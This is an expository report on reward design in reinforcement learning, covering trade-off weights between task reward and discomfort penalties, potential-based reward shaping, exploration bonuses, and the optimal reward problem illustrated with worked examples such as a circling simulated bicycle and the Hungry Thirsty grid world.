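# Designing reward functions from user experience: task motivation and discomfort penalties in reinforcement learning

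## Task reward, discomfort penalty, and what "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. Researchers have used it to play Go, heat buildings, drive simulated cars and train chatbots. The reward is easy to define in a board game, where the rules determine who wins, but harder to define for machines that work among people. A delivery robot, for example, may bring every parcel on time and still make the office unpleasant for the people in it. Designers therefore often build the reward from two parts, a positive score for completing the task and a penalty for the discomfort, annoyance or effort the machine causes people.

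### The learning loop

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent observes the state (the facts about the situation that it can use) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number calculated by the reward function. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, and learning means adjusting the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

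What the agent tries to increase is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its full value. An agent that maximises return will therefore accept a penalty now for a larger reward later, provided the reward is not too far off.

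A climate controller for a car cabin shows these parts in a real design. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins*, Brusey, Hintea and colleagues (2017) defined the agent's state as three temperatures: the cabin air, the solid parts of the interior and the outside air. Its 60 actions were combinations of four vent air flows, five vent temperatures and three positions of the recirculation flap. The agent trained in a simulated cabin, where it usually took the action with the highest estimated return but occasionally tried a random one to find out whether it was better.

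The environment supplies the states, the actions and the transitions between states, but not the reward. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the task's designer has to craft the reward, often from only a verbal description of the goal.

### The weight as an exchange rate

In its simplest form the two-part design is

R = T − w × D

where T is the task reward, paid for progress on the job or for finishing it, and D is a measure of discomfort. The product w × D is the discomfort penalty. The trade-off weight w fixes how much task reward one unit of discomfort is worth.

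Suppose a robot carries parcels across an office. It earns 20 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for every second of travel. The quick route takes 8 seconds but passes close to an occupied desk, where the robot spends 3 seconds within arm's reach of the person sitting there. The route around the desk takes 14 seconds and disturbs nobody. Without discounting, the quick route earns 20 − 8 − 3w = 12 − 3w points, where w is the discomfort penalty for each second within arm's reach, and the slow route earns 20 − 14 = 6 points.

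The quick route scores 9 at w = 1 and 3 at w = 3, while the other route scores 6 at both. The choice flips at w = 2, where both routes score 6. Since each second of travel subtracts 1 point, w = 2 means that one second of crowding the person at the desk is as bad as two seconds of delay. Someone should be able to defend that claim about people. A person can at least think about the question "How many seconds of delay would you accept to spare her one second of crowding?", whereas "Should w be 1.5 or 2.5?" is almost unanswerable.

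The value of w at which the robot switches routes also depends on the rest of the reward. If the designer multiplies every part of the task reward by ten, w has to grow tenfold to leave behaviour unchanged. Discounting also changes the switching point. Suppose the designer replaces the time penalty with a discount factor of 0.95 per second. The 20 points are then worth 13.3 by the quick route and 9.8 by the slow one, and three seconds of crowding, at seconds 3 to 5 of the trip, come to 2.4 discounted units. The robot now switches at a w of about 1.4. A robot with w = 1.7 therefore takes the quick route under the first scheme and the slow route under the second, even though people feel the same discomfort in both.

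Published rewards can be read the same way. In the car-cabin controller the exchange is between comfort and energy, and Brusey and colleagues report that a designer can adjust it for situations that demand more comfort or better energy efficiency. *SINERGYM* (2024), a simulated testbed for energy control in buildings, makes the same exchange, but the rate in its default reward takes some working out:

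R = −ω λ_P P − (1 − ω) λ_T D

Here P is power use, D is thermal discomfort measured from the limits of a comfort range, and the two λs are scaling constants. One unit of discomfort lowers the reward as much as (1 − ω)λ_T / (ωλ_P) units of power. When ω is 0.5, this ratio is λ_T / λ_P, so the trade-off between comfort and energy depends only on the scaling constants, even if an engineer chose 0.5 to weight the two equally.

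The discomfort penalty can also be nonlinear. *SINERGYM* offers an exponential version in which the penalty climbs steeply once the temperature leaves the comfort range. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the comfort mode subtracts the square of the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes and roughly what a passenger feels as a lurch. A jerk of 1 subtracts 1 point and a jerk of 2 subtracts 4, while driving exactly at the speed limit earns 1.5. The car therefore loses more points for one hard lurch than for several mild ones. That seems right for a passenger, but the shape of the curve is as much a judgment about experience as the weight is.

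If the weight is too high, the agent stops doing the harder parts of the job. Suppose the way round the desk is blocked and the robot can decline a delivery for a score of zero. In the first scheme, any w above 4 then makes declining the best choice. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in a trained system, described in *What Makes a Model Breathe?*. They taught a simulated arm with 26 muscles to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched the colour on a display, and subtracted from its reward for physical effort. With a large effort weight, the arm pressed only the buttons closest to where it started. As they lowered the weight, it reached more of them and eventually managed the whole task. When they lowered it further, failed attempts on the red button became more frequent. To find the upper and lower limits of the usable range, they had to train a new policy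 for each setting, which takes 12 to 72 hours for models of this kind.

### Whose discomfort, and how anyone would know

A stakeholder is anyone whose experience the system affects, whether or not they operate it. The woman at the desk is a bystander who neither sent nor ordered the parcel. In other systems, the relevant discomfort may be that of a customer in the back seat, a patient doing painful exercises with a rehabilitation device, or an operator who has to step in whenever the machine gets stuck. With several stakeholders, the reward becomes R = T − w₁D₁ − w₂D₂ − …, where each person's discomfort has its own weight. Leaving someone out of the formula is equivalent to giving their discomfort a weight of zero.

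The people who set the weights are often not the people who feel the effects. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) scores a heating and cooling system on comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, each scaled from −1 (worst) to 0 (ideal), and its three weights "represent operator preferences". It isn't improper for the operator to choose the weights, since somebody must, but the resulting policy reflects how much the operator values the occupants' comfort.

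*SocialDriveGen* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generates simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars and gives each simulated driver an angle φ that sets whose comfort counts. The reward multiplies the driver's own comfort and safety by cos φ and those of other road users by sin φ. At 0° only the driver's own comfort counts, at 45° everyone's counts equally, and at −45° the driver gains from other people's discomfort. The reward includes only comfort and safety for other road users because a driver can infer those from the outside, whereas another driver's destination is usually hidden. A designer who wants to penalize a bystander's discomfort is similarly limited by what can be observed.

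The true objective behind all these formulas is what the stakeholders want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for it. One proxy is the number of seconds the robot spends within arm's reach, but the woman at the desk may not mind its nearness and may hate its motor noise. The car-cabin controller uses a more elaborate proxy, an "equivalent temperature" that combines air temperature, radiant heat, air flow and clothing, with the clothing fixed at long trousers and a light short-sleeved top. Brusey and colleagues note that comfort models disagree about what to include and that a passenger may have a fever or different cultural preferences. In 200 simulated scenarios, their controller kept the cabin comfortable by this measure for 23% more of the time than the next best controller and used 13% less energy. The tests involved no passengers, so they don't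 establish how far these results carry over to people in cars.

A designer who knows exactly what people want may still be unable to express it as a reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an earlier observation that it is hard to put a sensible dollar figure on scuffing a wall. It also proves a more basic limit, that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action.

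The office robot can illustrate this kind of constraint. Suppose it passes two desks on each trip. The staff consider all trips that disturb at most one desk equally good, and a trip that disturbs both unacceptable. If disturbing nobody and disturbing only the first desk must score the same, then disturbing the first desk carries no penalty. By the same reasoning, neither does disturbing the second. Disturbing both then carries no penalty either, so the unacceptable trip ties for best. The designer can give up the demand for equality and penalize every disturbance slightly, so that the unacceptable trip at least ranks last. Alternatively, the state can include a count of desks already disturbed, so that the second disturbance can carry a penalty that the first did not. The count may well belong in the state anyway, since annoyance often builds up.

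### Three uses of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Writers on rewards like to sort them into intrinsic and extrinsic, and the two words have at least three incompatible uses.

The oldest meaning of the two terms comes from psychology. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, the psychologists most closely associated with the distinction, call a person intrinsically motivated when they do something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a separate outcome, such as pay or a grade. People can do the same activity for either kind of reason. Research on human-computer interaction has adopted this distinction. *From Attention to Participation* (2017), a review of what keeps people engaged with computers, relates it to the user's sense of control over the action and links intrinsic motivation to absorption in a task that matches the user's skill.

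In reinforcement learning the words describe parts of a reward function. Yu and colleagues define extrinsic reward as the incentive that comes from outside and relates directly to the task. Intrinsic reward is a bonus added to or generated within the agent, typically for exploring: points for entering states it has seldom visited, or for meeting events it failed to predict. A common recipe adds the two with a coefficient λ between 0 and 1:

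r = λ × r_intrinsic + (1 − λ) × r_extrinsic

The distinction is borrowed deliberately from psychology, and Yu and colleagues trace it to 1950 experiments in which monkeys worked at puzzles without any outside inducement. The fit is loose, though, because in Deci and Ryan's theory an expected prize can weaken a person's interest in an activity, whereas this reward function simply adds its two terms.

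The third use defines the terms from the user's point of view. The user's wish to get the task done is intrinsic because it comes from within, and discomfort is extrinsic because the system or the surroundings impose it. *Improving Search through A3C Reinforcement Learning based Conversational Agent* (2017) comes close to this use. Its search assistant earns a "task completion" reward at the end of an episode if the user downloads or buys something, and a separate "extrinsic" reward at every step, based on how the (simulated) user responds to the assistant's behavior. For example, the extrinsic reward is high if the user goes along with a suggestion to narrow the search and low if the user refuses.

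| Use | "Intrinsic" | "Extrinsic" | Where the task falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Acting for the activity's own sake | Acting for a separate outcome | Depends on the person's reason |
| Reinforcement learning | A bonus such as curiosity | The reward that defines the task | Extrinsic |
| User experience | The wish to complete the task | Discomfort imposed from outside | Intrinsic |

The last two rows give the task opposite labels. The user-experience reading also conflicts with psychology, where a man who wants his parcel for its contents has a textbook extrinsic motive. Even within engineering, usage varies. Tian and colleagues call a driver's comfort and safety intrinsic and the driver's goal, such as completing a lane change, extrinsic. Raising the "intrinsic weight" would therefore make their simulated drivers gentler, whereas under the user-experience reading it would make a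 system push harder to finish the job. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) uses "intrinsic" differently, for the social satisfaction that simulated players receive on top of the payoff fixed by the rules of their game.

This report uses the plain names "task reward" and "discomfort penalty" from here on to avoid confusion over "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". By the reinforcement learning definition, both are extrinsic whenever the people concerned want the task done and the discomfort kept low, because both are then part of the system's stated purpose. Below, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have their reinforcement learning meanings unless the description of a case makes clear that it uses another.

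### Three jobs a reward term can do

It is more useful to sort reward terms by their purpose. Some terms reward what a stakeholder wants for its own sake, such as the parcel being delivered or the woman at the desk being left in peace. Others reward a means to such an end. The comfort mode in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* rewards the car for keeping a suitable gap to the vehicle ahead, which matters to passengers only because it usually keeps them from crashing or being frightened. Still other terms exist only to help the agent learn. Abel and colleagues credit an earlier thesis with the distinction between reward that defines the task and reward that serves as "bread crumbs" toward it, and they liken this to the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic reward.

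Intermediate rewards serve a practical purpose. If the robot is rewarded only on delivery and starts out moving at random, it may wander for a very long time before it delivers anything, and until then it has nothing to learn from. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), a study of simulated pedestrians, lists the usual reward terms. A single reward for reaching the destination defines the goal, and a small reward at every step for getting closer speeds up training. Penalties apply for collisions and for straying from a comfortable walking speed, and some designs also penalize each step that passes. The same formula for this time penalty could account for the delay to somebody who is waiting or, if nobody is, merely discourage dawdling.

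Selder and colleagues removed terms from the reward for the button-pressing arm to show how differently they work. The full reward had a bonus for pressing the correct button, a term for the finger's distance from it, and the effort penalty. With the bonus alone, the arm learned to press the green button but flailed at the other three. With the bonus and the effort penalty but no distance term, it never began to move, presumably because every movement was penalized and the bonus was too hard to discover. No policy without the distance term succeeded more than 25% of the time. With the distance term and the effort penalty but no bonus, the arm moved to the right place but failed to press the buttons, knocking them from the side or stopping just below them.

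The effort penalty in these experiments has the same form as a discomfort penalty, and one version even subtracts for jerk, as the car's comfort mode does. But a simulated arm feels no discomfort, and the researchers use the term to steer the model towards movements that a human arm might plausibly make. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025), a later study that drew on more than 500 trained policies, advises leaving effort out unless the movement is unstable, for example if the arm trembles. This is reasonable advice for a term that helps produce good movement, but it doesn't apply to a penalty that stands for a patient's pain, because the pain matters however smooth the movement looks. Selder and colleagues also remark that even when a reward function "works", it is often unclear how far it encodes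 what a human stakeholder prefers.

Surveys of self-driving research distinguish between kinds of reward term. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. It sets aside terms that only improve learning, because they don't express a driving objective. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises designers to first define what counts as completing the task and then add only the attributes they need, because extra terms can conflict and obscure the main goal.

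The agent receives only the total reward, so a point the designer meant as a hint counts as much as a point for reaching the goal. If a policy can collect hint rewards indefinitely, it may earn more by never finishing the task. Potential-based shaping adds rewards in a form proven to leave the best policy unchanged, whereas an ordinary bonus for progress might change it.

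## A simulated bicycle: when an added reward changes the task

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes teaching a program to ride a simulated bicycle, first to stay upright and then to reach a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish article on the balancing stage, describes an agent that sensed the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing. It could twist the handlebars and shift its weight sideways. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over. In one run, none of the first 151 attempts got further than 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could balance for 1,000 seconds.

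Randløv and Alstrøm at first added a reward for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal during one half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other half. If the bonus is 1 point per metre of approach, with no penalty for moving away, each lap earns 60 points. Riding straight to a goal a kilometre away earns a total of 1,000 bonus points. The circling bicycle passes that total on its 17th lap and can keep earning more.

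### What one loop earns

A real task also has a reward for arriving, which might keep the bicycle on course if it is large enough. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which quote the passage about the circles, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row with the goal just beyond the last. Every step subtracts 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The direct ride takes three steps along the row and then enters the goal, for a return of −3 + 100 = 97.

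Now add 3 points for each step forward along the row. The direct ride earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. A loop of one step forward and one step back earns

(−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1

Without discounting, every loop adds another point, so the agent always gains by delaying its arrival. A prize of 1,000 would not change this, because the agent can postpone that too.

Discounting can hide the flaw. At γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth about 51 points and the direct ride about 103, so the best policy goes to the goal. At γ = 0.999, looping is worth about 501 and the direct ride about 106, so the best policy loops. A designer who tried only γ = 0.99 would think the bonus was harmless.

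In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox explains the error by adding up the agent's rewards. If the agent earns 1 point for each step towards the goal and 0 otherwise, its return is the number of such steps, so the task becomes to take as many of them as possible. Reaching the goal stops the agent from earning more. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells another example, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

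Giving each bonus only once would stop the looping. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus for a milestone can still change which route the agent takes, for instance by making a detour to the milestone worthwhile.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping failures to the form of the bonus, and proved that another form is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

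F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Adding F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This holds for any choice of potentials, including a foolish one.

The proof consists mostly of adding up F along an episode. The first move earns γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second earns γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which counts in the return only after multiplication by γ, the third counts after multiplication by γ², and so on. The total begins

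[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second. The γ²Φ(s₂) in the second bracket cancels its counterpart in the third, and the sum collapses like a telescope. After T moves, only the two ends are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode began. No policy can change the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Likewise, in any state s the agent reaches later, the value of every available action shifts by −Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to any policy, optimal or not, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original task.

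When an episode ends after a finite number of moves, γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to end. If the potential rises towards the goal and a fall ends the episode, a bicycle that falls near the goal keeps more of the added reward than one that falls far away, so the agent might learn to fall near the goal. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends fixes this, a remedy Forbes and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state, after which no more reward arrives.

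Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the converse of the theorem: among bonuses attached to moves between states, only the potential form is safe without further assumptions about the environment, apart from rescaling the reward. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular environment, as the 3-point bonus is at γ = 0.99. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

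Klassen repairs the row of positions by giving them potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well. Without discounting, a step forward still earns −1 + 3, but a step back now earns −1 − 3. The loop comes to

(−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2

which is exactly what two wasted steps lose in the original task. The direct ride earns 106, the original 97 plus the 9 points of potential between start and goal.

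With discounting, the bonuses in a loop no longer cancel exactly. If γ = 0.99 and we subtract 9 from every potential, the goal has the required potential of zero, the start has −9 and the next position has −6. The step forward earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−6) + 9 = 3.06, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−9) + 6 = −2.91. After discounting, one loop earns a net bonus of 0.18 points. But an agent that loops forever collects a total bonus of only 9 points, the same as it would for riding directly to the goal. The choice between them therefore depends on the steps wasted by looping and the missed prize, not on the bonus.

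The potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how quickly the agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with different estimates of how good each action is, set by the potential. The potential therefore works as a first guess, which experience can correct. The ideal guess is the true value of each state, meaning the best return obtainable from there. In one of their tests, Ng and colleagues approximated this value on a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time. They used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and this potential sped up learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad guess can slow learning by an arbitrary amount.

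### Discomfort written as a potential

The theorem has an awkward consequence for discomfort. In a smaller version of the office robot's task, the straight route has three cells. The robot starts in A, passes through B, which is right beside the woman's desk, and delivers its parcel in C. The delivery earns 20 points and each step subtracts 1, so this two-step route earns 18. A route that avoids B takes four steps and earns 16.

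A designer who wants the robot to keep away from the desk might express the discomfort as a potential, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = −5 and Φ(C) = 0. Without discounting, the move from A to B adds

Φ(B) − Φ(A) = −5 − 0 = −5

and the move from B to C adds

Φ(C) − Φ(B) = 0 − (−5) = +5

The robot gets its 5 points back as it leaves. A plain penalty of 5 for entering B has no such refund.

| Discomfort term | Route through B | Route around B | Best route |
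|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 16 | Through B |
| Potential of −5 in B | 18 | 16 | Through B |
| Plain penalty of 5 for entering B | 13 | 16 | Around B |

The potential version still adds up to zero with discounting. At γ = 0.95, entering B adds 0.95 × (−5) = −4.75, and leaving one step later adds 5, which is discounted to 4.75. If the robot stops beside the desk, each extra step there adds 0.95 × (−5) + 5 = +0.25. These gains offset the heavier discounting of the final 5, so the total is zero however long the robot stays. Staying beside the woman all morning therefore adds the same total as never coming near her, though she would surely not consider the two equivalent.

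The designer might try to keep the robot from recovering the penalty by making the potential the negative of the total discomfort so far. The total never falls, so the robot gets no points back when it leaves B. But the potential has to be zero when the episode ends. If the robot has disturbed two people at 5 points each, its last move takes the potential from −10 to 0 and returns all 10 points. If the designer keeps the penalty by dropping the requirement that the potential end at zero, the term is no longer pure shaping and can change the best policy, as the designer intended.

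So a penalty that should change what a fully trained robot does cannot be pure shaping. It changes the objective, and the designer has to justify that change. Setting the penalty at 5 points, as in the table, implies that disturbing the woman once is as bad as five steps of delay. Neither faster training nor a smoother learning curve is evidence for that.

The theorem is about optimal policies, so potentials can still influence the robot while it is learning. A low potential in B acts as a pessimistic first guess of B's value and may keep the robot away from the desk until experience corrects it. The theorem also doesn't rule out that an altered objective helps a learner too limited to find the optimum. Once the plain penalty is in the reward, the designer can add a potential that estimates the future discomfort from each state. The robot may then learn the gentle route sooner, while the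 penalty still determines whether that route is best.

Knox found shaping in most of the published driving rewards he reviewed. He recommends first writing a reward for the objective alone, then adding shaping as a separate function if necessary, and plotting the return with and without shaping during training. For the circling bicycle, the return with shaping would have risen and looked like success, while the return without shaping would have stayed flat. Under Knox's approach, the discomfort penalty belongs in the reward for the objective.

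### Exploration bonuses that the agent gives back

The refund defeats the purpose of a discomfort penalty, but it is what the designer needs for an exploration bonus. The bonus rewards the robot for visiting new parts of the office only to help it find good routes. Once it has found them, the bonus should have no influence.

Ordinary novelty bonuses don't have this guarantee. An agent rewarded for encountering things it cannot predict may keep watching a screen of flashing random images, a failure known as the noisy-TV problem. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that two current bonuses, E3B and NovelD, are not potential-based and may therefore change the optimal policy. They also don't fit the 1999 theorem easily, because novelty depends on everything the agent has seen, not just the current state.

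Forbes and colleagues extended the proof to potentials that depend on such a history and used it to convert existing bonuses. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), lets the agent collect its novelty bonuses as usual and subtracts them all on the last step of the episode. The final subtraction is the running total from the office example with the sign reversed. A related method, generalized reward matching (GRM), can subtract each bonus after a fixed delay instead. Both methods require that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. In two small test environments, a grid with a locked door and a walk along a cliff edge, the conversions kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up training.

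Subtracting the bonus at the end becomes a problem in long episodes. Discounting shrinks a late subtraction far more than an early bonus, so the subtraction has to be much larger to cancel the bonus. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus worth 1 point at the start requires a final subtraction of about 2.7 points in an episode of 100 steps and about 23,000 points in an episode of 1,000 steps.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested this on an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that an agent needs an exploration bonus to find them consistently. The baseline was random network distillation (RND), which trains one neural network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. The agent gets a bonus for states where the prediction fails, which usually means the state is unfamiliar.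 With PBIM, the agent never earned any task reward, because the enormous final penalty stopped it from learning. They ran each version of PBIM only once, but the arithmetic makes the result believable. GRM did best with a one-step delay, but still earned significantly less than plain RND.

They also tried policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which fades the bonus to zero during training. In this case, the bonus reached zero by the halfway point. The agent did well early on, then got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. In this game, the agent evidently still needed the bonus when the policy-invariance guarantee took effect.

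The paper's own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes the bonus only when it would mislead the agent, instead of refunding all of it. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. If the bonus would make an action that is worse for the task look attractive, ADOPS lowers it just enough to prevent this. If the bonus would steer the agent away from a good action, ADOPS raises it. A variant, ADOPES, phases in these corrections because the estimates are poor at first. Over 20 runs of each method, ADOPES earned more reward than plain RND (p = 0.038), and both ADOPES and ADOPS beat the earlier methods.

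ADOPS preserves the optimum with bonuses that have no potential form. This does not contradict the converse of the 1999 theorem, which concerns bonuses chosen without knowledge of which actions are best for the task, because ADOPS uses estimates of those actions. Its guarantee therefore depends on the estimates becoming accurate and on the learning algorithm converging, and the evidence that it works at scale comes from one game. ADOPS would not help with discomfort. A plain penalty that made the robot avoid B would steer it away from the better route for the task, so ADOPS would cancel enough of the penalty to send the robot back past the desk.

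Work from 2026 tends to build the potential directly, so the additions and subtractions happen at every step and no conversion is needed. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) derives its exploration bonus from a potential based on a learned measure of how states differ, and proves that the bonus leaves the best action in every state unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its potential from a model that interprets images and text, and keeps improving the potential throughout training. An earlier extension of the theorem allows the potential to change, provided that each bonus uses the potential as it was at the start of the move and as it was at the end. This condition is hard to meet in the many systems that learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they sample repeatedly. Bahrpeyma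 points out that a replay buffer separates the time of a move from the time when the potential changes, whereas the theorem assumes that the two advance together.

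## The Hungry Thirsty grid world: rewarding relief from a discomfort that is not the goal

The bicycle rode in circles because a bonus had changed its task, but a reward that changes the task can also help an agent too limited to learn well from the plain task reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* with a simulated creature that has to deal with thirst before it can eat.

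### A world where only eating counts

The Hungry Thirsty world is a 6 × 6 grid that walls divide into four rooms, with gaps connecting them. One corner always has food and another always has water. These corners are chosen at random at the start of the agent's life and stay the same for all 75,000 steps. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and the agent cannot eat while thirsty.

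The measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, whether or not it is thirsty. But the agent soon becomes unable to eat if it never drinks, so it has to travel back and forth between food and water. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which later used the same world, puts the longest walk between the two at 16 steps. Even if no move fails, the agent has only a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) of finishing that walk before it is thirsty again.

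The agent learns by Q-learning: it keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects the table as it goes. Singh and colleagues did not write its reward by hand. They considered only rewards that depend on hunger and thirst, so that four numbers between −1 and 1 define each one, and tried 3,240 combinations. For each combination they simulated whole lifetimes in randomly drawn worlds and averaged the success measure. This was the winner:

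| State | Success measure | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

While the agent is hungry, which is most of the time, each thirsty step costs it 0.04 points more than a step without thirst. Singh and colleagues call this difference the thirst penalty. Every reward that beat the best thirst-blind reward had a positive thirst penalty, and performance peaked at 0.04. Only a narrow range worked. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more often, but made this so profitable that it didn't eat enough. (The last two rows look odd, since the agent earns more when thirsty, but Singh and colleagues leave those states out of their calculation because they are so rare.)

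A thirst penalty can help the agent learn even though relieving thirst is not the goal. Without the penalty, drinking brings no immediate reward. The agent has to discover that a drink followed by a long walk and a meal leads to reward, and Q-learning passes that information back through the table one step at a time. With the penalty, drinking improves the very next reward, so the agent can learn the way to the water before it learns that drinking helps it eat.

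The negative rewards for hunger also encourage exploration. All value estimates start close to zero, so an action that has led to −0.05 soon looks worse than one the agent has not tried, and the agent tries something else. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise matches the success measure exactly, but does not encourage exploration in this way. It did very poorly, and Singh and colleagues suspect that this is why.

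The thirst penalty could change which policy is best because it is not potential-based shaping, which would return the lost points when the agent drank. Larger thirst penalties do change the best policy.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues turned the search into a general definition. The optimal reward for an agent is

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

where R is the set of candidate rewards, h is the full history of the agent as it learns with reward r in a randomly drawn world, F is the measure that scores this history, and E is the average over worlds and chance events. They had evolution in mind, with F as an animal's reproductive success. For an engineered system, F is whatever the designer wants, such as parcels delivered with few people disturbed. The agent never receives F. It learns from r, and the designer picks the r whose resulting behaviour scores best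 on F.

If the candidates include a direct copy of F, the optimal reward can't do worse than that copy. Whether it does better depends on the agent. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tests this with a simulated bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. When the bird eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. A worm can be up to 8 steps away, so a bird that plans only 3 steps ahead often finds no reward within reach and wanders at random. The paper adds a reward for actions the bird has not taken recently in the same place, which makes the bird search systematically.

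The added reward made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, since that bird ignores every reward. It also didn't help a bird that planned 8 or more steps ahead, because that bird already behaved optimally. At planning depths in between, it helped a lot, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

In another version, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but couldn't see a worm until it stood on it. With the designer's measure as its reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random, which ate one every 167. With the best added reward, it ate one every 13 steps. A bird that could also remember which corridors it had checked ate one every 9.

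So the added reward compensates for a weakness in the agent, and a stronger agent needs less of it. The thirst penalty is an example, because the simulated creature's thirst doesn't matter in itself and a planner that knew the whole world wouldn't need the penalty. But the discomfort of the woman whose desk the office robot passes does matter in itself, so it belongs in F however capable the robot becomes.

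The distinction also means that a design can have two trade-off weights. Suppose F treats one second of crowding as equal to two seconds of delay. The reward that makes a particular robot score best on F might treat it as equal to three, for instance because the robot learns too slowly from a milder penalty. The weight in F describes how people weigh crowding against delay, so a designer who replaces the robot's learning algorithm should expect to change only the weight in the reward.

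The definition also blurs the line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. In a companion experiment, Singh and colleagues put the food in boxes, which were empty for the first 10,000 steps of an agent's life. The best reward still penalised a hungry agent less while a box was opening (−0.01 a step instead of −0.05). Agents therefore practised opening empty boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared. The paper labels the reward for opening boxes intrinsic and the reward for water extrinsic, although neither act adds to the success measure by itself. A longer article, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), concludes that no firm computational feature separates the two kinds, and that rewarded behaviours differ only in how directly they lead to success.

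### Learning the added reward by gradient

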